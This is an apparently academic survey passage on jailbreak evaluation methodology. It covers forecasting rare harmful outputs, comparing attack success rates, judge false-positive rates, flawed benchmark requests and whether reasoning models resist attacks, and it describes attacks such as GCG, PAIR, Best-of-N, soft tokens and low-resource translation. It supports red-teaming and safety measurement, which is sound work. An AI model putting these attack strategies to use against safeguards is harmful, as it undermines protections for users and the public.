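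"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" found that the highest elicitation probabilities, meaning the chances that particular prompts produce a harmful response, grow predictably with the number of prompts. Suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts reach a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the top 1 in 1,000 reach 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the top 1 in 10,000 will reach 10⁻² and the top 1 in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no harmful response, yet we could predict from its measurements that a much larger release was likely to include a prompt that works one time in ten.

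To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts, S, that score above each level:

log S(ψ) ≈ cψ + d

Here c is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that about one prompt in n should exceed. Converting that score back to a probability gives the forecast.

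The line has some theoretical support. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which log S is nearly linear at high scores. They justify this choice by analogy with the power laws seen in training language models, so the evidence for it comes mainly from how well the forecasts worked.

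For their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues used an attacker model to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 harmful questions. They made forecasts from small subsets of these prompts and compared the forecasts with the highest elicitation probability in larger subsets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

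Across all the worst-prompt tests, including those with evaluation sets of only 100 prompts, 72% of forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it can lead a developer to believe that a model is safe to release. The tail method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a *log-normal* baseline. The baseline fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts, so ordinary prompts largely determined its forecast for extreme ones. The tail method tends to forecast too high, since an unbiased forecast would be too low about half the time.

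Because the line is fitted to only ten prompts, one unusual prompt can change its slope. The method also has two of the faults that Kazdan and colleagues found in the other straight-line fit: the ten points are not independent, because they come from one ranked list, and the highest scores vary most from one sample to another. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to the choice of evaluation prompts and propose adding uncertainty estimates.

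The chance of one specific sentence is also only a stand-in for the chance of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses to each prompt and counted those that contained a key term. The highest probabilities often followed the expected pattern. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. An outside tester without log-probabilities would have to sample responses this way, which takes many more queries.

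### What the forecasts assume

Kazdan and colleagues assume that every attempt at a request is independent and has the same chance of success. They exclude methods that use earlier responses, so their forecast does not cover PAIR or TAP. A tester could treat a complete PAIR stream or TAP run as one attempt, since separate runs don't influence each other. The forecast would then apply to more runs of the same length, but not to longer runs.

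Extrapolation also assumes that the chance of success stays fixed after the test. A provider that notices thousands of similar requests may block the account or add a filter, and an attacker may switch to a better method. Feng and colleagues stress that the fitted α and β apply only to one set of requests and one combination of attack, target and judge.

Extrapolation also magnifies a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and the model never gives a harmful response to a particular request. After 100 attempts, there is about a 10% chance that the judge has recorded at least one success. After 10,000, a false success is almost certain. A forecast could therefore predict the judge's verdicts accurately and still be wrong about whether the model can be jailbroken.

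Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation prompts and the prompts sent after release come from the same distribution. They guaranteed this in their experiments by drawing both sets from the same pool. After a real release, however, attackers adapt their prompts to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues suggest building the evaluation set from past usage or a small trial release, then updating the forecast as new prompts arrive.

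## When can two attack success rates be compared?

People often use attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger, but the rates may come from tests with different requests, judges and numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many such published comparisons do not support their conclusions, and they set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful.

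The first condition is *conceptual coherence*, which means that the two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial as an analogy. Suppose 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after three years, and 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after two. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better, because they measure survival over different periods. Adding patients would make both figures more precise but wouldn't make them comparable.

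The second condition is *measurement validity*, which means that each test must measure what it claims to measure. In a jailbreak test, that is α, the true probability that the attack succeeds on a request from the chosen distribution, under the stated conditions. A tester can't observe α directly, so a list of requests stands in for the distribution and a judge stands in for the definition of success. A flaw in either one can make the measured rate wrong.

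### 89% against 31%

Chouldechova and colleagues first examine a comparison from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced *generation exploitation*. This attack keeps the wording of the request and varies the settings that control how the model picks tokens, such as temperature. On a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for generation exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that the new attack was more effective.

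The two figures are based on different numbers of attempts. For generation exploitation, Huang and colleagues collected eight responses at each of 49 settings for each request, 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge marked that one. The result is roughly an ASR@392, the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds. For GCG, they ran the suffix search for 500 steps, generated one response with the final suffix, and judged only that, which gives an ASR@1. A fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produced during its search and counted a success if any of them worked.

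Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. They used the 100 requests from the original study and collected 49 responses to each request at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success among their 49 responses rose with temperature.

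The success rate over 49 responses can rise while the single-response rate stays the same. In an invented example with two requests, one succeeds on 40% of attempts at a low temperature and the other never does. At a higher temperature, both succeed on 20% of attempts. The average single-response rate is 20% at both temperatures, but with 49 responses per request, only one request succeeds at the low temperature, while both almost certainly succeed at the higher one. In the experiment, raising the temperature similarly lowered the chance of success for many requests but lifted others slightly above zero, and 49 attempts were enough to turn small chances into successes. On the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the single-response rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings had some effect there apart from the repeated attempts.

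### Other differences that share a name

Papers also use the same term for different calculations. In Chu and colleagues' large comparison of jailbreaks, "Top-1" counts a request as broken if any version of the attack works on it. In the paper on GPTFuzzer, an attack that inserts harmful requests into prompt templates, it means the success rate of the single best template across all requests. If ten templates each break a different tenth of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 10%. The best template's rate will also tend to be too high if the tester picks that template using the same requests on which the rate is calculated, because part of its lead will be luck.

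When success rates are compared between kinds of harm, a model may comply with more requests about adult content than about hate speech only because the adult content requests were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing scores on a beginner's test in one subject with scores on a graduate test in another. They consider the comparison reasonable if both sets of requests reflect what users actually send. It then shows which kind of harmful request the model complies with more often in practice, but not which safeguard is weaker in any absolute sense.

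Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, using the same 50 requests and the same judge. One, DeepInception, places the request inside a fictional scenario, and the other rephrases it repeatedly. With one response per request for DeepInception and up to 25 for rephrasing, rephrasing succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. With at most five responses for each, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rephrasing on 16%. Neither ranking shows which attack is stronger in general, and the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, because the second test also cut rephrasing from five separate searches to one.

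### Sending the unchanged request again

A jailbreak should at least succeed more often than sending the original request the same number of times, but many papers never check this. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models and allowed roughly 50 attempts per request, but their baseline sent each unchanged request only once. The difference in success rate between a jailbreak and that baseline therefore reflects both the jailbreak and about 49 extra attempts.

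Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts as well, sending each of the study's 160 requests unchanged to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at a temperature of 2.0. This model was one of the safest in the study, yet at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak, the random-search attack from Andriushchenko and colleagues, had reached 88%, and most of the others had stayed below 60%.

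The 83% and 88% come from different judges, so the five-point gap between them means little. The 83% probably also overstates how often the model gave harmful help. Chouldechova and colleagues used a small classifier released by Huang and colleagues, and also argue that many of the 160 requests are not really harmful.

Nguyen and colleagues later ran a similar test with more clearly harmful requests. They sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to the same Llama 2 model, 100 times each, at their software's default temperature of 0.8. The table gives the share of requests with at least one success under each of four judging methods.

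| How success was judged | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
| The classifier from Huang and colleagues | 80% |
| A larger language model scoring how specific and convincing the response is | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | About 42% |

With a single response per request, all three automated judges found no successes. Repetition alone therefore seems to have produced successes on a large share of the requests, though perhaps only half as many as the classifier counted. The 42% from the informal reading is a rough figure because that reading had no written criteria.

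Resampling is a much weaker attack on some other models. In tests by Hughes and colleagues, it succeeded on far fewer requests than Best-of-N did. The strength of this baseline depends on the model and the temperature, so researchers can't reuse a figure from an earlier study.

### How a judge's errors distort a comparison

Two tests can count attempts in the same way and still give misleading rates because of the judge. A judge has a *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of real successes that it flags, and a *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of failed attempts that it wrongly flags. With one response per request, the average measured rate over many repetitions of the test is

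E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

The first term counts the real successes that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true attack success rate, α = 50%. The judge gives the right verdict on 80% of responses from each system, but its errors are split differently between missed successes and false alarms. On the first system, it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60% and makes the second system look considerably less safe.

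If the tester knows both error rates, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both systems. But the tester needs separate error rates for each combination of system and attack, so people have to label a sample of responses from each one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely report these error rates.

The choice of judge can reverse which of two models has the higher attack success rate. In results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% and 36%.

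Attacks can also produce responses that a particular judge misclassifies. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Across three models, it succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to the refusal-phrase check and 2.7% according to the larger language model, which placed it first and last, respectively, among eight attacks. Of the 50 Vicuna responses they examined, 31 merely translated the request back into English, and so contained neither a refusal nor harmful help.

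No judge in that study was consistently the strictest. For DeepInception, the classifier gave a success rate of 0%, while the language model gave 37.3%. A tester therefore can't correct for the choice of judge by assuming that one always gives higher rates than another.

### Why false alarms matter more with more attempts

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, independently of one another. The chance of at least one false success in 100 responses to the same request is

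1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A perfectly safe model would therefore have a measured ASR@100 of about 63%. The table shows how its measured rate depends on the judge and the number of responses.

| Responses per request | FPR of 0.1% | FPR of 1% | FPR of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 392 | 32% | 98% | nearly 100% |

Missed successes matter less as the number of attempts grows. If 10% of responses to a request are harmful and the judge catches only half of them, it still flags 5% of responses, and after 100 attempts it has almost certainly flagged at least one. False alarms, however, accumulate with extra attempts, so a judge that works well for single responses may be unsuitable for a test with a large query budget.

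The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent, but they probably cluster. A model may refuse a given request in nearly the same words every time, so the judge will tend to flag all of those refusals or none. If the judge always flags the refusals to 1% of requests and never flags others, the false part of the success rate stays at 1% however many attempts the tester makes.

False positive rates also depend on the kind of response. If the judge in the PAIR tests had raised false alarms independently at a rate of 1%, it would have flagged at least one response for about 60 of the 100 requests on Claude 2.1, but it flagged none. Most false alarms come from responses that are evasive, garbled or only superficially compliant, not from plain refusals.

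### What people find when they check the judges

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels on two collections of responses. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one, performed best on both. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the 400 responses in one collection and 95.2% of the 330 in the other, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. Each collection came from researchers who had also designed one of the six judges, which could have given that judge an advantage, but JADES did best even on the collection its designers had not built.

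The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did worse, with 85.5% accuracy on the collection of 330. The published percentages imply that it caught 55 of the 73 real successes, missed 18, and wrongly flagged 30 other responses. It would have reported 85 successes instead of 73, so its total was off by only 12 even though 48 verdicts were wrong. A judge can come fairly close to the human success rate because its misses and false flags partly cancel out, but they may not cancel out for another attack or model.

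The results were much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which ran several attacks on four open models and had people label 6,642 responses that an automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its description of the ratings agrees with the counts.) A different version of StrongREJECT came second in Mu's comparison, with an accuracy of 89.5% on the first collection.

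These results are compatible because a judge looks less reliable when fewer of the responses are harmful. The audit included Best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts per request, and nearly all attempts in such a test fail. Suppose only 0.3% of responses are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. For every 10,000 responses, it flags 27 harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones, so 79% of its flags are wrong. Mu's collections contained a much larger share of real successes, which makes the same judge's verdicts look far more reliable.

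In one comparison from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks when scored by the judge, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful. This suits a test that stops at the first flagged response, but it lowers the rate too much when a request has several flagged responses, since any one of them may be a real success. For this reason, the paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request.

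The finding weakens the comparison by He and colleagues in which Best-of-N outperformed PAIR and TAP on average, because an automated judge decided the results. It does not undermine the success rates that Hughes and colleagues originally reported for Best-of-N, because people reviewed every apparent success.

The paper's title refers to a further test, in which four other judges had to separate harmful from harmless responses in a balanced sample and did only slightly better than chance. But StrongREJECT had already flagged every response in the sample, so the sample left out the obvious refusals that judges usually get right. The result shows that a second judge is a poor check on the first judge's doubtful cases, and doesn't mean that judges guess at random across a whole test. Voting may not help either, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. A panel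 such as Franco's, which required four of five models to agree, protects against one model's mistakes but not against mistakes the models share.

The audit could not count the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, because people labelled only the responses it had flagged. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) checked for both kinds of error. It tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with requests in English and Hausa, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Two experts then labelled 270 of the responses. The judge had missed 26 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones, so it underestimated the success rate.

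Said and Sani give error rates of 9.6% for misses and 3.7% for false alarms, both as shares of all 270 responses. Their other figures imply that about 195 responses were harmful and 75 were safe, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. It made more misses than false alarms only because most of the responses were harmful.

The formula for judge error shows why studies find bias in different directions. With both error rates at 13%, a true success rate of 72% becomes a measured rate of about 66%, as in this sample, while a true rate of 5% would become about 17%. The judge would shrink the gap between the two models from 67 points to 49, making the vulnerable model look safer and the robust one look more vulnerable. As models improve and real successes become rarer, false alarms are likely to be a larger problem than missed successes.

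A judge may also favour models from its own family. In a sample of 150 responses, the Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses as safe and the GPT-4o judge rated 18% as safe, while both judges rated 40% of Claude's responses as safe. This is weak evidence of such a bias, because the difference for Gemini 3 Pro is only four responses if the sample was split evenly between the three models.

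Judges sometimes disagree about what counts as harmful, and more accurate judges would not remove those disagreements. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) had six language models judge the same responses. They mostly agreed about violence and other overt harms. For automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most responses as unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges were far more lenient. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. A judge has an error rate only relative to a definition of harm, and human labels depend on a definition too. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a willing answer as harmful even if its instructions would not work, whereas StrongREJECT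 scores how specific and convincing an answer is.

### Requests that are not really harmful

Even a perfect judge would not make success rates comparable if the requests were harmless. In the study by Chu and colleagues, single unchanged requests succeeded 31% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 52% on Vicuna. In some categories, the rate was between 80% and 94%. Either these models had almost no safeguards in those categories, or many of the requests were harmless.

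Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and concluded that many were harmless. The adult content category included questions about how to use dating apps and how subscription websites charge their customers. They checked each of the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI usage policy that was probably in force at the time, and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that clearly broke no rule. Several requests asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, without giving it enough detail to do so. In the example responses that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the one clear violation.

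Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce an explicit ban. If most of the requests were permissible or borderline, the high rate is weak evidence that the ban failed. Harmless requests also make attacks harder to tell apart, because nearly every method, including simple resampling, will succeed on them.

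Unrepresentative requests can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that many requests in AdvBench and HarmBench signal their harmful purpose with wording that a real attacker would probably avoid, such as a wish not to get caught. A model could learn to refuse requests with such wording without recognising the same purpose in plainer language. This is a bigger concern for tests that send requests unchanged than for methods like PAIR, whose attacker model rewrites them.

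Golchin and Wetter also found many near-duplicates in AdvBench. By their measure of similarity, only about 11% of its 520 requests were distinct from all the others, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems and 84% of the requests in HarmBench. Duplicates give a few kinds of harm extra weight in the success rate. They also make the result look more precise than it is, because a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. Chao and colleagues selected 50 AdvBench requests partly to avoid duplicates, and several later papers reused their selection.

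Choosing requests that are easy to judge creates a different bias. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a subset of 41 HarmBench requests on which the average accuracy of its judges rose from below 60% to 70%. A tester who uses this subset gets more reliable verdicts but leaves out the subtler harms that are hard to judge, and the model may be weak on those.

A comparison can be unfair even when both models are tested on the same well-chosen requests. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a benchmark is no longer a valid measure of a new model if the model's developers included it in the training data. A model that has learned to refuse the published requests may score better than its predecessor but be just as vulnerable to requests it has not seen.

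## What can these tests show about reasoning models?

A reasoning model does extra computation on every input, much as test-time defences for image classifiers did. Many of those defences looked strong only because their designers had tested them with weak attacks. Tests of a reasoning model could mislead in the same way. A gradient-based attack might fail because the reasoning blocks the gradient, even though other methods would easily find a jailbreak. This argument is by analogy and has little direct evidence behind it.

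### How reasoning can get in a gradient's way

GCG adjusts a suffix to make it more likely that the model begins its answer by agreeing. An ordinary model starts its answer straight after the request, so the attacker can compute that probability, and its gradient, in one pass. A reasoning model first writes a *trace*, r, which may run to thousands of tokens. For a prompt x, the probability of a compliant answer y is an average over every trace the model might write:

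p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

There are far too many possible traces to add up, so the attacker has to sample a few. The gradient of the average has two terms:

∇p(y | x) = average over r of [ ∇p(y | x, r) + p(y | x, r) · ∇log p(r | x) ]

The first term is the effect of the suffix on the answer when the trace stays the same. It is easy to compute but may be tiny, because the answer is largely settled once the model has concluded in its trace that a request is harmful. The second term is the effect of the suffix on which traces the model writes. Each sampled trace counts in proportion to p(y | x, r), which is close to zero for any trace that ends in a decision to refuse. If only one trace in 10,000 leads to compliance, a few hundred samples will usually reveal almost nothing about this term.

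Athalye and colleagues describe three kinds of obfuscated gradient, and reasoning models have a rough counterpart to each. Picking a token is a discrete step with no useful gradient, like thermometer encoding, and a reasoning trace contains thousands of such steps. The trace also varies from run to run, like the defence that randomly resized each image. Averaging over many random resizings defeated that defence, but a resized image still shows the same object, whereas two traces can reach opposite conclusions.

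The analogy with PixelDefend is weakest for length. PixelDefend's gradient had to pass through every stage, so it could shrink along the way. A language model's answer can draw directly on the prompt as well as the trace, so the gradient has a short route if the trace is fixed. But estimates of the gradient of log p(r | x) tend to get noisier as the trace grows, because that term is a sum over all the tokens in the trace.

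*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a direct test, on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. One attack used *soft tokens*, lists of numbers fed into the model in place of the numbers that represent real tokens. The attacker can change soft tokens smoothly, so gradient descent works on them directly. The models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as the correct one plus 1. The team sampled traces from the model and adjusted the soft tokens to make those traces, followed by the wrong answer, more likely. They then tried the soft tokens on new problems, for which the model wrote new traces.

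With several unrestricted soft tokens, the attack soon succeeded almost every time, so reasoning had not made the gradient useless. The team then limited the soft tokens to the size of ordinary ones. This made the attack harder to optimise, and the team was less confident that it was the strongest possible. Longer reasoning lowered the success of soft-token attacks in nearly all the arithmetic tasks.

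Longer reasoning may have caused that decline by helping the model follow its instructions, or by making the attack harder to optimise (gradient masking). The soft-token results alone can't show which. In the same study, two gradient-free attacks on the same arithmetic tasks also succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, which gradient masking can't explain. At least part of the gain in robustness on these tasks therefore seems real.

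### When the two attacks search different sets

Against an image classifier, a gradient attack and a gradient-free attack search the same small set of pixel changes. If the gradient-free attack finds an adversarial example that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack searched poorly. GCG and PAIR search different sets of prompts. GCG keeps the request and searches for a string of tokens to append, while PAIR searches fluent rewrites of the request. A model can therefore refuse nearly everything in one set and comply with much of the other, even when its gradients are fully informative. R2D2, a model trained to withstand GCG, behaved this way.

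If PAIR beats GCG, then GCG is not the best attack available to someone with full access, because they could run PAIR too. But GCG may have lost because it searched among the wrong prompts, so we can't conclude from this result alone that its gradient was misleading.

Comparing two attacks that search the same set would give better evidence of gradient masking. For example, a gradient search and a random search could both look for suffixes of the same length, using the same requests, judge and amount of computation. If random search did clearly better, that would suggest the gradient is a poor guide. The comparison is less clean on a reasoning model than on an ordinary one, because random search relies on the log-probability of a compliant opening, which comes after the reasoning trace and depends on it. The same suffix can score well on one run and badly on the next, so the search will keep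 some useless changes and discard some good ones. PAIR and Best-of-N avoid this problem because they need only the final response.

If only the gradient attack fails, and the judge was right about the other attack's successes, the model is not robust, and the gradient attack's low success rate should not count as evidence that it is. The gradient attack could have failed because of masking, training against suffixes, too few steps or a programming error.

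If only the gradient-free attack fails, the model has a weakness that this attack missed, perhaps because its budget was small or because its attacker model writes only fluent text. This is a practical problem for an open-weight model because anyone can run the gradient attack. For a closed model, the practical risk depends on whether an outsider could find the same input or transfer it from another model. A soft-token success is even weaker evidence. Zaremba and colleagues note that ordinary interfaces don't accept soft tokens, and one they examined was far from the numbers for any real token, so there may be no text that has the same effect.

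When both attacks fail, the model may be robust to everything in the two sets, or both searches may have been poor. Two failures are more reassuring than one only if the attacks have different weaknesses. A gradient search and a random search over suffixes are both hindered by the randomness of the reasoning trace, so they could both fail on a model that PAIR would break. Human attackers are a useful check, and they found working jailbreaks for o1-preview at every level of reasoning that Zaremba and colleagues tested.

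### Does more reasoning make a model harder to attack?

Jones and colleagues cite Zaremba and colleagues' paper as evidence that extra computation at inference time can improve robustness to jailbreaks. The paper supports this for some tasks but not others.

Robustness improved most clearly on tasks with an unambiguous rule. In the arithmetic tests, with attack effort held fixed, the attack success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the attacker's instructions were hidden in web pages. The developers had not trained the models against these attacks. In a few arithmetic tests, attack success first rose with reasoning and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think that a model with very little reasoning could not follow the attacker's more complicated instructions, such as multiplying the right answer by seven. A tester who compared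 only two low settings could therefore conclude that reasoning makes the model less robust.

Tests with harmful requests gave mixed results. One test combined 60 requests with 35 known jailbreaks and averaged the worst tenth of the responses to each request. By this measure, robustness rose almost steadily with more reasoning. In another test, an attacker model that worked much like PAIR had up to 25 attempts per request. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, with little sign that more reasoning helped.

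Zaremba and colleagues attribute the second result to the judge. The attacker model often began by removing the harmful intent from a request, leaving a question the target was allowed to answer. The judge then compared the answer with the original request and counted the attack as a success. If this explanation is right, the test is weak evidence for or against robustness.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, also found no clear gain on harmful requests, and their test had no attacker model to change the question. They used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and controlled the length of the reasoning trace by cutting it off at a limit or prompting the model to continue. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests whether it had 100 tokens for reasoning or 16,000. But QwQ-32B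 resisted about 35% of prompt injection attacks with 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000.

The prompts probably explain the difference. In the injection test, they included an explicit rule against following other instructions in the data, so longer reasoning gave the model more chance to notice and apply that rule. Harmful requests are often ambiguous, and the model has to rely on what it learned in training about where the limits are. Zaremba and colleagues similarly argue that reasoning helps a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar case but doesn't supply a rule that is missing or unclear.

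The results of their test with human attackers fall between these. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The team then tested each level with the 80 prompts found at the other four.

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
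| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

On average, the highest level took about twice as many attempts per success as the lowest, and the three in between were nearly the same. Each average is based on only 20 successes. If the attempts had been independent, chance alone would typically shift such an average by about a fifth, so the only fairly clear difference is between the highest and lowest levels.

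The last row probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning. The lowest reasoning level was tested on prompts that had worked against higher levels, while the highest was tested on prompts that had worked against lower ones. Attacks that succeed against robust targets tend to be stronger. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later competition, attacks that broke the most robust model worked on 44% to 81% of tries against every other model, while attacks that broke weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

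An attacker can also target how much a model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues describe a "think less" attack, which made o1-mini reason much less and comply with the attacker more often, but had less effect on o1-preview. A tester therefore needs to record how long the model actually reasoned, as well as the reasoning level requested.

At every requested reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning traces than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues think the model had become stuck in unproductive loops in these cases. Confusing inputs may cause both long traces and mistakes, so comparing long and short traces at one level doesn't show what happens when a developer raises the level.

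### Results with reasoning on and off

Some models let the user turn reasoning on or off, which lets testers compare the two modes directly on the same tests. Most of the published results are for prompt injection, so they apply only indirectly to harmful requests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports such results for three models. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the model had no additional safeguards.

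| Setting | Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.41% |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.29% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.39% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 6.04% |
| Web browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Web browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Web browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% |

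For Opus 4.8, reasoning cut the success rate by more than half in coding but nearly doubled it in the browser. The number of scenarios with at least one success also fell in coding, from 38 to 23 of 40, and rose in the browser, from 60 to 81 of 129. A single figure for the effect of reasoning on this model would therefore be meaningless.

The three settings also used different attacks. In coding, Gray Swan's automated attacker had trained on earlier models. In computer use, it trained directly on the test cases. The browser attacks came from professional red-teamers. The change of direction may therefore be due to the attacks as much as the settings.

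Most of the differences between Opus 5 with and without reasoning are too small to interpret. In the computer-use test, all successful attacks on Opus 5, with and without reasoning, came from one of the 14 scenarios. Training between versions made a much larger difference than turning reasoning on or off. In the browser test, the attack success rate was 4.30% for Opus 5 without reasoning and 31.5% for Opus 4.8 with reasoning.

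Other comparisons show small effects. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. It calls the evidence on reasoning inconclusive, because turning reasoning on helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally and longer reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their own competition on two variants of the Kimi K2 model. The attacks worked 35% of the time on the variant without reasoning and 30% of the time on the one with it. People had developed some of these attacks against the reasoning variant, so its real advantage may be larger.

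Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.45% of plain harmful requests in standard mode and 99.06% with extended thinking. Harmful responses therefore fell from 1.55% to 0.94%, a drop only slightly larger than the combined margin of error. Because the requests contained no jailbreaks, these results can't show how either mode would hold up against a search for them.

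### Capability, reasoning and robustness

Reasoning makes models better at difficult tasks, but the UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between models' capability and their resistance to attacks. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the average success rate of attacks from the 2025 competition. In a linear fit, GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success between models (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes differences in safeguards mostly to how much effort developers put into building and testing them.

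This is compatible with the gains that Zaremba and colleagues found, because they varied the amount of reasoning within one model, while the institute compared different models. In a hypothetical example, more reasoning halves the attack success rate of two models, from 2% to 1% for one and from 20% to 10% for another that is better at science. Attacks on the more capable model would still succeed ten times as often. Differences in safety training between developers can easily outweigh the effect of reasoning.

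The two studies also measured different things. A high GPQA score can come from a larger model or better training data, with no extra reasoning. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that GPT-4.5, which it describes as ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not proportionally more robust. In the competition, people attacked agents in varied scenarios, while the strongest evidence for reasoning comes from artificial tasks with clear rules.

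These explanations account for only part of the disagreement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini gained little from reasoning in the competition, where each was compared with itself. The benefit seems to depend on the model and the task in ways that researchers don't yet understand well.

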